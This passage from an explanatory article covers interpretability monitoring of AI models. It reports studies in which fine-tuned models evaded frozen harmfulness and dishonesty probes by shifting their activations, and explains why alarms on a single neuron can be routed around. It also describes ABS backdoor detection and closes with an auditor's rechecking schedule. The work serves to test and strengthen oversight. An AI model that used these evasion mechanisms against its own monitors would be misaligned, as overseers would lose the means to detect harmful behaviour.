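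Alternatively, the original latents may have changed their meaning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this less likely, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. But an SAE can do that even if a few of its latents now respond to something else, so good reconstruction doesn't rule this out.

### Training against probes

Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to fool the tool instead of behaving better. Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested when this happens in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026). They fine-tuned two models that comply with harmful requests. The only training signal came from probes for harmfulness, apart from a term that kept the models close to their original predictions. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B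 against probes for dishonesty.

They compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 nonlinear ones, and also compared three update rules. Frozen probes stayed unchanged, continuously updated probes were trained further after every change to the model, and retrained probes started from scratch each time.

The models quickly evaded frozen probes. The probes' loss went to zero, but the models' answers stayed harmful, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved in the same direction, which put the harmful ones on the harmless side of the probe's fixed boundary. For example, if the probe scores harmful answers at 2 and harmless ones at −2, with the boundary at 0, lowering every score by 3 gives −1 and −5. The probe then flags nothing, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

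Continuously updated probes reduced harmful answers. When Qwen3-14B was under pressure, they also raised its share of honest answers from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, and to 70% with the 16 nonlinear ones. However, the models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright, and often replied with garbled text or changed the subject.

The researchers then fitted a new linear probe to each fine-tuned model. The table shows each probe's AUROC for harmfulness on held-out examples, using the best layer.

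| Probes used in training | Update rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear | Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear | Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One linear | Retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear | Frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear | Continuously updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear | Retrained | 0.84 | 0.86 |

For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98–0.99 after training with continuously updated probes. A probe could still detect harmfulness under every update rule, even where the original probe had become useless. But some later layers became harder to read in the retrained regime.

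This is good news for an auditor who can build a new detector, but these examples came from a fixed dataset. The result shows that the models still represent whether a text they read is harmful, and is weaker evidence about what they are about to write. When one model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe, a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". On the test of honesty under pressure, new probes scored only 0.69–0.72, but the score for the original model was also low, at 0.73.

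Training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty. In BLOCK-EM, one pass through the data took about 92 steps, and the misalignment came back during longer training. The two set-ups differ too much to compare strictly, but we can't assume that the signal would survive ten times as much training.

### Is one unit easier to route around?

Suppose fine-tuning rewards a model for bringing the sum of two neurons, A and B, to 4, and a developer penalizes A. The model then minimizes

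(4 − A − B)² + λA²

However large λ is, the model can reduce this to zero by setting A to 0 and B to 4. The behaviour is as strong as before, and an alarm on A is silent. If the penalty covers both neurons, the model minimizes

(4 − A − B)² + λ(A² + B²)

and the best it can do is to set each neuron to 4/(2 + λ). With λ at 10, the sum is only 0.67. The penalty now works because there is nowhere else for the signal to go.

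Real models usually have other components that could take over from a monitored neuron or head. Cavus and colleagues found close partners for most of their hallucination neurons, and GPT-2 has backup heads.

BLOCK-EM mostly supports the argument. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of penalized latents from one to 20, misalignment fell as the number grew, with a sharp drop at around 13. Penalizing only the three latents added just before that drop did little, so the drop seems to have depended on the size of the set. Expanding the set to 100 with latents from the new search also kept misalignment lower during longer training. But that set was both larger and better targeted, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and targeting.

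In the probe study, varying the number of continuously updated probes from one to 64 made little difference, and 16 frozen probes failed just as a single frozen probe did. Layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so even 100 fixed latents leave the model thousands of directions to use. Updating a probe helps because the probe can then follow the signal, and the updated probes turned by up to 90 degrees during training.

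A fixed alarm on one neuron has both weaknesses, because it covers a single direction and doesn't adjust when the signal moves. Neither study penalized an individual neuron of the model itself, so neither directly measured how quickly such an alarm would fail. The closest evidence is the frozen linear probe, which reads thousands of coordinates and still failed within 50 steps.

### Searching for a hidden backdoor

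An auditor may have no examples of a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Researchers faced this problem in image classifiers with backdoors, which work normally until a secret pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. A yellow rectangle made one test model label any picture "airplane".

Artificial Brain Stimulation, or ABS, looks for the neuron behind the backdoor without having seen the trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, describe how it works. (This is a different Liu from the one who steered neurons in Qwen and Llama.)

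1. ABS runs the classifier on an ordinary image, holds the other neurons in a layer fixed, and sets one neuron to a range of values.
2. It records how the score of every label changes. A neuron is suspicious if a high value strongly raises the score of one label whatever the image shows.
3. It keeps the most suspicious neurons, ten of them according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), and tries to construct a trigger that would activate each one.
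4. If a constructed trigger consistently turns images of other classes into the same label, ABS reports a backdoor.

The last two steps are necessary because a harmless neuron can also favour one label. A wing detector should raise the score for "airplane".

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 classifiers with backdoors and 144 without. It detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings, using one image per label. An earlier method, Neural Cleanse, found 67% of medium-sized triggers on one dataset with all 50,000 training images, but only 20% with ten images.

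These results depend on the assumption that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. Liu and colleagues said that more advanced attacks might violate it, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that later work did. Liu and colleagues also said that searching for groups of neurons would take much more computation. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 103 million pairs of MLP neurons. In language models, a harmful behaviour can also be worded in many ways, so there may be no single output to watch for. Models can also be trained to evade monitors that read their activations.

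### A schedule for rechecking

How much an auditor has to repeat depends on the kind of training. The lightest check, reading one unit on a small fixed set of prompts, takes so little compute that it can run throughout fine-tuning, as the seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues did.

| When | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|
| Before further training | Save the test texts, the unit's activity on them, the threshold and the error rates. Build a second detector and keep it out of training. |
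| At every saved copy during fine-tuning | Run a small fixed set of texts and compare the unit's activity with the saved values. Run the full check early if its average or spread has clearly changed. |
| After each training run, before release | Label new examples from the whole activity range, set a new threshold, and measure recall and false alarms on the new model's own answers. Repeat the ablation tests and the search for other units. |
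| After training that penalized the unit or a related signal | Discard the old alarm. Fit a new detector from scratch, test the behaviour directly, and repeat both if training continues. |
| When the auditor doesn't trust whoever trained the model | Treat a silent alarm as no evidence of safety. Rely on tests of behaviour and on detectors that the trainer could not have trained against. |
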